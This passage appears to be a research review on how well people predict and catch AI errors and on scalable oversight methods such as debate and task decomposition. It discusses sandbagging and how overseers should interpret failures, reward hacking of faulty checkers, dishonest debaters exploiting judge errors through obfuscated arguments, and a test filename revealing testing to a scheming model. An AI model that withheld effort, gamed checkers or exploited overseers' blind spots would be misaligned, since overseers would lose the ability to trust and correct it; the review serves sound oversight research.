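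These errors persisted even with a lot of feedback. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of one set of problems and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use people for the first set and the AI for the second, which would solve about 14.4 of 20 problems, compared with 13.2 for always using the AI.

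When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", these figures were 15% and 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the results suggest that part of the problem is how human a model seems.

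An odd mistake can also make people distrust a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. The wrong answers were all equally useless, but some were more reasonable mistakes than others. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Participants who saw the less reasonable errors lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. A chemist who sees a model miscount the atoms in a simple molecule might likewise reject its sound synthesis plan.

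### How far people generalise

People who see a model get one question right or wrong don't assume it will do the same on every other question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what they call the "human generalization function" in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* The function describes how seeing a model answer one question changes a person's belief about how it will answer another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

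For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom gives little reason to expect a correct answer in arithmetic. But a small language model trained on the judgements could predict fairly well which pairs would change someone's mind. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one. A wrong answer to a basic question about colour, for example, would probably lower people's confidence that the AI could answer a complex chemistry question, while a correct answer would make little difference.

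Such inferences can make a better model more dangerous to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is better by any ordinary test. A user of the first model will soon learn to use it only for arithmetic. But a user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of calculus and get wrong answers.

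The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing each model's answers with the beliefs that people would form about it. They scored how well the two matched, from 0 to 1. For a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.57. For a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it is right, and who therefore treats a wrong answer as 99 times as bad as a missed correct one, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best for this user, at 0.392.

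That reversal is weak evidence because the difference is tiny and the researchers used the small language model to predict people's beliefs instead of asking people about each of the eight models. All eight are also now obsolete. But the basic argument doesn't depend on these scores. How much an overseer can safely infer from a few good answers depends on how regular the model's abilities are, as well as how strong it is.

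### Do experts predict a model's failures better?

No published study seems to directly test whether experts in a subject predict which tasks a model will fail better or worse than non-experts do. The existing results can't settle this, because the studies used different tasks and models. Non-experts' expectations predicted errors well in the *Nature* study, but its items ranged from trivial to nearly impossible. The experts in Virgolin and colleagues had a harder task, because they ranked questions about a single law.

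The experts in *SciPredict* could tell to some extent which results were predictable, but an expert blind spot could hide some of the difficulty from them. Non-experts don't have this blind spot, but they may judge difficulty mostly by how technical a question looks.

A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Chemists and non-chemists could predict which of the same 100 synthesis problems a model will fail. A random half of each group would see a reference answer to each problem before predicting. Comparing the predictions with the model's results would show whether expertise or knowing the answer makes people too optimistic about the model, and whether either helps them identify the problems it fails.

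## Does expertise help people catch a model's errors?

Specialists can catch errors in a model's work that most people would miss, but the clearest examples come from people checking work in their own narrow field. People without the relevant knowledge tend to agree with the model, even after looking for evidence themselves.

Expertise could also help people predict errors before they read an output, which is a different skill from finding errors in it. Experts' difficulty ratings, such as those for the questions on the EU's AI Act, are predictions. An overseer who predicts errors badly can still be good at finding them if they look in the right place.

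### Answering what you know and copying the rest

A 2022 Anthropic experiment seemed encouraging for people who know less than the model. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY, both alone and with an AI assistant they could question. MMLU draws on school, university and professional exams. QuALITY questions are about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

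| Question set | People alone | Assistant alone, at its best | People with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 67% | 77% |

The figures for people come from only four participants per set, who answered 100 questions in each condition. Anthropic dropped a fifth person from each group for doing better alone than the assistant did. This made sense in a study of people who know less than the model, but it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

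A person can achieve a gain like the one on MMLU without catching any of the model's errors. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and knows which ones. If they guess on the rest, they will score about 55%. Suppose also that a model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on the rest, they will score 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%, beating the model by 16 points without examining any of its arguments.

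Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest that this strategy explains part of Anthropic's result. They reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to get an MMLU question right if their conversation with the assistant went beyond one exchange. A replication showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the assistant had helped, longer conversations should have led to more correct answers.

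This is only modest evidence, since people probably talk longest about the questions they find hardest. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY, where participants could check the assistant's claims by asking it for a quotation and looking for it in the story.

Copying the model's answer unless the person knows better stops helping as models improve. If the model already knew everything the person knows, the two together would score the same as the model alone. The person also risks copying the model's errors. Anthropic reported that participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

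### Questioning the model about unfamiliar subjects

To see how people manage without knowing the subject themselves, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again.

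Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

Each participant faced one question that the model had originally got wrong, so there were 192 chances to catch an error. Participants gave the right final answer to 72 of these questions, or 38%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of these successes had little to do with catching an error. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model supported the right answer this time. In another 12, participants got nothing useful from the model, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere against the rules, or seem to have chosen the opposite of what they intended. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

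People can look for contradictions in a model's answers without knowing any law or medicine, but Recchia and colleagues point out that this method would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. This made them more sceptical. They moved less toward the model's original answer and were more accurate than the other participants when that answer was wrong. The accuracy result needs some caution because the researchers had not planned that analysis.

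Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people improved. The probabilities that people gave were less accurate with the arguments. Their average Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for people who had not read them. When a model is right three times out of four, being suspicious of it can lead people to doubt correct answers.

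### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Participants in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on much the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

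Participants averaged 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, and neither group beat the model. Experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% were likely to help a non-expert.

More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among later participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have found support for one of the model's claims and become more confident in its conclusion. Similarly, a chemist could become more confident in a plan after confirming that a supplier sells every starting material, without learning whether the third step works.

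The sources may also have misled people. If GPT-4 had picked up a common misconception from the web, people who searched the web could have found it too. Either way, these participants had access to good information and plenty of time, and still did no better than if they had copied the model.

A small comparison group suggests that seeing the model's answer first may have held some people back. Ten people who researched the questions without AI also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. We would expect this if a model's answer pulls everyone toward the model's own accuracy, which helps weak researchers and hinders strong ones. But the experimenters did not assign people to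 this group at random, and ten people are too few to establish the effect.

Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The results also provide little evidence about experts, because the researchers chose subjects that participants were unlikely to know.

### Confident wording and long explanations

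People who can't judge a claim by its content may judge it by its style. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, telling them to sound authoritative in some cases and unsure in others. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each text, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

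The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the difference was larger when the text was assertive. They also reported more errors in hesitant texts than in texts with the models' usual tone, whereas the researchers found fewer.

Hosking and colleagues made the "expert" labels themselves. They were experts mainly in the sense that they checked carefully, and they also knew what they were testing. Comparing their labels with the crowdworkers' therefore can't show whether the crowdworkers needed more knowledge, time or motivation.

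Longer explanations can also mislead people. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people were more confident in a model's answers when it gave longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate.

Someone who knows the subject doesn't need to rely on tone or length, but that doesn't mean they will ignore them.

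### Teachers checking an AI judge

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, recruited 12 people with general teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The raters scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

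The researchers planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and used 26 of these errors in their analysis. Raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

Raters disagreed with the altered scores 44% of the time. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's unaltered scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A four-point error on this scale turns the worst score into the best or the reverse, yet raters missed nearly half of them. Raters may have been unsure in some of those cases, since the researchers counted a neutral response as a miss.

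These rates also mean that a rater's disagreement is weak evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of an AI judge's 1,000 scores are wrong. Raters would reject 44 of them, but would also reject 90 of the 900 correct scores, so only about a third of their objections would be justified.

Raters revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing an altered AI score and 17% after seeing a correct one. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own, but a rater who has already scored a video sensibly should keep that score when the AI suggests a bad one. Only 17% of the revisions after an altered score moved toward it, or about 11 out of 312 judgements.

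The teachers deferred much less than the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study. Those participants also answered before they saw the model's answer, but they were mostly guessing, while the teachers had watched the video and formed an opinion. This may explain the difference, but the tasks were also very different. The teachers' independence also meant that they made limited use of the AI's good scores. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the raters' average error fell only from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment, and some of that improvement may have come from practice.

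The 44% figure doesn't measure how much knowing the subject helps, because the researchers excluded planted errors that raters could not recognise from the video alone. But one video, about meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm), contained a real error that did require such knowledge. The video said that DNA replicates during the stage called prophase I, but replication happens before the cell starts to divide. All 12 raters initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge identified the mistake.

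Many biologists would probably have noticed the error immediately. Teaching experience evidently doesn't make up for a gap in subject knowledge, and a general label such as "expert rater" can hide that gap from people who rely on the ratings.

### Mathematicians marking AI-written proofs

The best recent evidence on true specialists comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four systems and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the resulting 39 proofs. At least two referees with expertise in the problem's field read each proof, without knowing which system had written it. Editors then combined the referees' reports on each proof into one verdict.

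The editors judged 5 proofs essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Some of the rejected proofs could easily have fooled a reader from another field. For a geometry problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers and derived the answer from it. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. In another proof, the same model cited a result about random processes as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning there can be exceptions on a set of measure zero. The problem depended on this distinction. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors remark that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

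The referees also noticed that the AI systems tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Sometimes the systems justified a key claim only by appeal to "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain it. A reader who took detail as a sign of care would be reassured by the parts that mattered least. A specialist's sense of difficulty helps in finding these errors, because someone who knows which step should be hard can go straight to it and check whether the proof deals with it.

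Specialists also notice uncredited borrowing. Three systems adapted Richard Schwartz's earlier proof about paper Möbius bands to solve a problem he wrote. One followed parts of the proof line by line, including its terminology and labels for points, without citing it. Both referees spotted this.

We can't tell from the project what share of errors the referees caught. Nobody planted errors in the proofs, and the referees' reports were the standard of correctness, so an error that every referee missed would not appear in the results. Some proofs were hard to check. One referee called a correct proof "quite difficult to check line-by-line". For another proof, the referees spent a long time on a claim that the AI had wrongly presented as known. They decided that the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and the editors rejected the proof.

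Human graders have also caught errors that automated checks missed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and submitted only proofs that had passed a panel of AI checks. The official graders gave four of the six proofs full marks but gave the other two only one point out of seven each. Two separate AI evaluations had given those two proofs more credit.

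The problem setters' remarks show why finding errors differs from predicting them. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the work behind their problem, but two of the three systems that returned an answer produced essentially flawless proofs. Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on his, and all four systems failed. Anyone predicting from these times would have wrongly expected the systems to do better on Guth's problem. Abouzaid and colleagues also published one explicit forecast about AI. The setters of a problem about matroids, which generalise the idea of independence in algebra, gave an advanced system a 40–50% chance of verifying the key construction properly. None of the four systems did. Ten problems are far too few to judge the setters' forecasting, but referees could find the errors without having predicted them.

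The systems have since improved. In the next batch, which First Proof (2026) reported in October, the best system solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. The supply of specialists has not kept pace. That month, OpenAI released AI-written proofs addressing 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others. First Proof used 30 referees for 39 proofs. At that rate, the roughly 216 results without a complete computer-checked proof would need about 166 specialists.

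### When the expert's own answer is wrong

Experts can also misjudge which answers are wrong. A grader who compares outputs with a reference answer inherits any mistake in it, even if they know the subject well.

Expertise helped people answer the questions in *GPQA* (2023), but specialists still often disagreed with the question writers. Rein and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were working toward a doctorate in the same field chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Where the specialists disagreed with the writer, some questions were probably too hard for them, and others may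 have been ambiguous or had the wrong reference answer.

Models are now good enough to expose errors in experts' own solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The researchers initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. With web access, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems.

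An overseer who sees a strong model disagree with a reference answer should therefore check both. But disagreement can reveal only some of the errors in an answer key. If the model makes the same mistake as the expert, their answers match and the overseer has no reason to check them. Matching mistakes are unlikely when the answer is a long number, as in many of these physics problems, but could easily happen on a question with two options.

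According to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), experts often have to work through a long solution in detail themselves before they can spot a logical error in it. An expert who only reads the solution may miss an error they know enough to find.

### Is the curse of knowledge to blame?

The curse of knowledge explains few of these failures. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments knew too little about Lojban or evidence law to overestimate how obvious the answers were. Deference fits their behaviour better. It also better fits the *Nature* study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, in which people accepted wrong answers to questions they could tell were hard. The teachers who missed the error about meiosis did not know the relevant fact. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers may have missed some errors because they rushed, but they may also have lacked knowledge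 or trusted a confident tone.

The First Proof referees repeatedly objected to missing steps in the AI's proofs. They knew enough to fill in such gaps without noticing them, and some had seen how the argument should go because they compared the proofs with the human solutions. Their objections are evidence against a strong curse of knowledge, at least among referees who know that their job is to find gaps and that a colleague is reading the same proof. A chemist who has ten minutes to rate a plan may be less careful.

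The curse could also easily distort how the referees judged gaps in a proof. The editors told referees who were unsure how serious a gap was to imagine a mathematician who knew the field. If they were confident that this person could fix the gap without anyone needing to review the correction, they should ask only for minor revisions, and the proof would count as a pass. This requires a referee to estimate how hard the fix would be for someone else, perhaps after already seeing how to do it. A referee who finds the fix obvious could be too lenient. The project did not test whether this happened.

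Dariusz Kalociński and Theodore Slaman's comment on the problem contains a possible example of the same bias. They needed several days to find their solution, but a referee said that an expert who knew certain earlier papers well could solve the problem in a few hours. The referee may well be right, since two of the systems solved it with arguments similar to ones in those papers. But people also tend to underestimate a problem's difficulty once they know how to solve it.

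In *TheoPhysEval*, the curse may have led experts to leave necessary information out of their questions. After the tests, Chandra and colleagues found that two problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use. A physicist who always uses the same convention can easily forget that there are others. The researchers changed the marking to accept the alternatives they had seen. Without that change, they could have marked a correct answer wrong because it didn't use the convention the setter had in mind.

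The one problem that no model solved gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues note that the setter of such a problem has information that the solver lacks, and that the solution depends on a loose reading of the question's terms. A setter who already knows the equation may find that reading natural, so failing this problem is weaker evidence that the models lack ability than failing a clearly worded one would be.

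## What does a wrong estimate of difficulty cost in oversight?

The harm from misjudging difficulty depends on how the overseer uses the estimate. An overseer who thinks every task is somewhat easier than it is can still choose sensibly which outputs to check, because the tasks stay in the same order of difficulty. The same mistake does more harm when the overseer uses the estimate to decide how long to check an output or what a failure means. The next three examples illustrate this with invented numbers.

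### Choosing what to check

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 110 of which contain an error. Half of the tasks look easy to the overseer and half look hard. The overseer has time for 500 checks, and a check of a flawed output catches the error 80% of the time. The table compares checking the hard-looking half with checking 500 outputs at random.

| Errors in the easy-looking half | Errors in the hard-looking half | Errors left after checking the hard-looking half | Errors left after random checks, on average |
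|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 30 | 66 |
| 55 | 55 | 66 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 102 | 66 |

In the first row, the overseer catches 80 of the 100 errors in the half that looks hard. The other 20 remain, along with the 10 in the unchecked half. Random checks cover half of the 110 errors on average, wherever they are, and catch 80% of those, or 44.

The overseer's sense of difficulty therefore helps whenever more than 55 of the 110 errors are in the hard-looking half. This condition is easy to meet, and people probably meet it on most tasks, since models usually fail more often on what people find harder. Only resolution matters at this stage, but calibration matters earlier, when someone decides how many checks to pay for. A manager who expects 30 errors instead of 110 may think 500 checks are excessive.

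The choice is more complicated if errors in the hard-looking outputs are also harder to notice. Suppose the easy-looking half contains 40 errors and a check catches 80% of them, while the hard-looking half contains 70 errors and a check catches 40%. Checking the easy-looking half would catch 32 errors, and checking the hard-looking half would catch 28. An overseer who always checks the hardest-looking tasks can therefore catch fewer errors than one who also considers how hard the errors are to notice.

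### Deciding when to stop

Now suppose that a chemist who checks a flawed synthesis plan for *t* minutes has this chance of finding the flaw:

chance of finding the flaw = 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

Here *T* measures checking difficulty in minutes. After *T* minutes, the chemist has a 63% chance of having found the flaw, and each further minute raises that chance by less than the one before.

The chemist assumes that *T* is 5 and stops after 10 minutes, expecting to catch 86% of flaws. If *T* is really 20, the chemist catches only 39%. Reaching 86% would have taken 40 minutes.

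The chemist will also trust the plan too much after checking it. If 10% of such plans are flawed, finding nothing in ten minutes should lower the probability of a flaw to 6.3%, but the chemist will put it at 1.5%. Good resolution doesn't prevent this mistake, because a chemist who knows exactly which plans take longest to check can still stop too early on all of them.

But a plan that is harder to check doesn't always deserve more time. Suppose the chemist has only five minutes for two plans that are equally likely to be flawed, one with a *T* of 5 and the other with a *T* of 20. The chemist should spend all five minutes on the first, because that gives a 63% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, compared with 22% for the second. The formula also assumes that anyone who keeps looking will eventually succeed. A chemist who knows nothing about enzymes may never find the flaw in an enzyme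 step, so asking a colleague would help more than spending another half hour on it.

### Interpreting a failure

The last example concerns a model that fails a task. The overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is deliberately withholding effort, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model that withholds effort is certain to fail this task. How suspicious the overseer should become depends on how often an honest model would fail it:

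probability of withholding = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × honest failure rate)

When a model fails, an overseer who thinks an honest model would fail only 5% of the time will raise the probability of withholding from 5% to 51%. If an honest model would really fail 60% of the time, the probability should rise only to 8%. The curse of knowledge tends to make overseers underestimate the honest failure rate, because someone who knows the answer finds it hard to see how an honest model could miss it.

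A second failure on a similar task widens the gap. If an honest model's failures are independent, the overseer will now be 95% sure that the model is withholding effort, when the correct figure is 13%. But an honest model that fails one task is likely to fail similar ones too, so even 13% is probably too high.

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake. One who finds a task very hard may assume that an honest model would fail it 60% of the time, when the true rate is only 5%. That overseer's suspicion will be 8% when it should be 51%.

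### Random and systematic errors in ratings

In these examples, the overseer's mistakes don't change the model. When developers train a model on the overseer's ratings, it also matters whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

Suppose raters make mistakes at random, rejecting 20% of correct answers and accepting 20% of wrong ones. Raters then reward correct answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. The gap is 60 percentage points, down from 100 with perfect raters, but training still pushes the model toward correct answers.

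Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use for training, and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. But another model's training collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

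Systematic errors can be much worse because a model can learn to exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with deliberate faults. One version accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something resembling computer code, followed by an invented result. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy stalled at 64%.

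Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one, and accuracy stopped improving too early. Egashira and colleagues then made the checker accept close answers on only one side of the correct value. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the results were worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

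The experiments used artificial faults in automatic checkers, so they show what systematic errors can do but not how often human raters make them. But misjudging difficulty could plausibly cause such errors. If raters believe that enzyme steps are quick to check, they will skim all of them, and a plan with a flaw in an enzyme step will get a good rating more often than a plan with a flaw elsewhere. Adding raters won't help much if they share this belief. If three raters are each wrong on 20% of answers, the majority will be wrong on about 10% when their mistakes are independent, but on 20% when they all make the same mistakes.

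Errors may also cluster on the hardest tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that, when used as a checker, wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If human raters made errors in a similar pattern, their ratings would be least informative on the tasks where developers most need help.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems doing safety research will keep the errors that reviewers miss. They also expect these systems to make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, a system writing a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to that model that it is being tested. A reviewer who thinks to look for this mistake can easily catch it, but their own experience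 of research gives them little reason to look.

### What debate asks of its judge

Methods of scalable oversight still require someone to judge the difficulty of something.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question. A person then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this could work for a large change to a computer program. The first AI writes the change, and the second claims that one function returns the wrong value. The two AIs trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library the program uses. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

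The debaters explore only one path through the argument because the whole argument may be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a person could follow may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when a version only an AI could check is short.

The judge therefore doesn't need to know how hard the original task was, but debate assumes the judge can settle the final disputed point. A newer version of the method, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), still relies on debaters reducing the problem to something simple enough for a person to judge. If the final point only looks simple, the judge may rule on it with misplaced confidence, as a chemist might when two debaters disagree about whether an enzyme will accept a certain molecule.

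UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why even rare mistakes by judges could be a problem. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask. A dishonest debater will win more often by steering the debate toward that 1%. The proposed solution is to let the opponent overrule the judge on a small share of questions, so that a claim wins only if the argument for it can survive that many errors. The right share is hard to know, since there may be no correct answers to compare the judge's with.

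The experimental evidence on debate is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast its title describes, but its results also vary between AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to using debate for training. It also cites an earlier comparison of oversight methods in four games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

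### Splitting a task into simple parts

Another approach is to split a hard question into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, in which developers combine the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard question. This assumes that someone can tell which subquestions are simple enough to answer reliably.

A few wrong estimates of difficulty can matter a lot. Suppose a question has 20 parts, and the final answer is right only if every part is. If people answer each part correctly 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will get the whole question right 67% of the time. If two of the parts are harder than they look, and people get those right only 70% of the time, the figure falls to 34%.

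An expert with a blind spot could easily stop dividing a task too soon, because they may see several decisions as one simple step. The people who answer the parts may also share misconceptions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can deal with this, because those methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

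Splitting an argument into parts can also help a dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that in debates between people, many of them about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the flaw. This is called an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime. The honest debater can show this with a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X* and none larger than *X*. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which unless they can factor the number. If the debaters keep dividing the range into smaller ones, nearly every claim the judge checks will be true.

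To decide such a debate, the judge would need to know how hard a flaw would be to find. The honest debater's failure to point one out suggests that the argument is sound if a flaw would be easy to find, but it is almost no evidence if finding one would take years. A judge who underestimates the difficulty makes the same mistake as the chemist who trusts a plan after finding nothing wrong with it in ten minutes.

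In the RSA-2048 case, the honest debater might be able to explain why factoring is so hard. But Barnes and Christiano found no such way to tell honest arguments about physics from dishonest ones. Honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point to favour the honest side.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a type of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and labels the estimate too high or too low. If it is right about the direction, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the error. The process repeats until a person judges the final point.

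Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither AI knows which is false. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the overall claim, because one subclaim must be false. The subclaim the prover chooses will probably be true, so the estimate for it will be only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again by splitting the next claim into ten, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from hiding it.

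Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a method that is "agnostic to the difficulty of the subproblems". Nobody has to decide which subclaims are hard, because the estimator can express uncertainty about all of them. But the estimator can also defeat some good arguments by expressing slight doubt about many of their parts. An honest prover is therefore guaranteed to be able to win only with arguments that withstand such doubts.

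The researchers measure this with a number, *ρ*. If the answer to each subclaim has at most a small probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. A five-step synthesis plan fails if any step fails, so its *ρ* is 5. A proof with 100 essential steps has a *ρ* of 100.

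Arguments that depend on a long chain of steps are therefore the hardest for this method. If the prover can't find a sturdier argument for a true claim, it will lose. This failure is safe, but it limits where people could use the method. The result is still theoretical, and in a July 2026 revision the researchers corrected an error in their main theorem by changing the definition of stability. UK AISI's list of questions for experiments includes whether obfuscated arguments actually arise in debates between AI systems.

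### Training on easy tasks

Developers could also avoid asking people to judge hard tasks. They could train a model on tasks that people can label reliably and hope that it applies what it learns to harder ones. This requires people to identify the easy tasks.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave this idea some early support in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, and mainly tested Llama-2-70b, now an old model. They defined difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how hard a question was for smaller models to learn. Which questions counted as hardest often depended on the measure.

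The researchers compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones, after training on hard ones, and with no training:

share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions produced 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones did. In the main experiments, this share was between 70% and 100% for each of the six human measures of difficulty.

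This "training" often meant only showing the model about ten solved examples before each question. Hase and colleagues think it mainly brought out knowledge the model already had. The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

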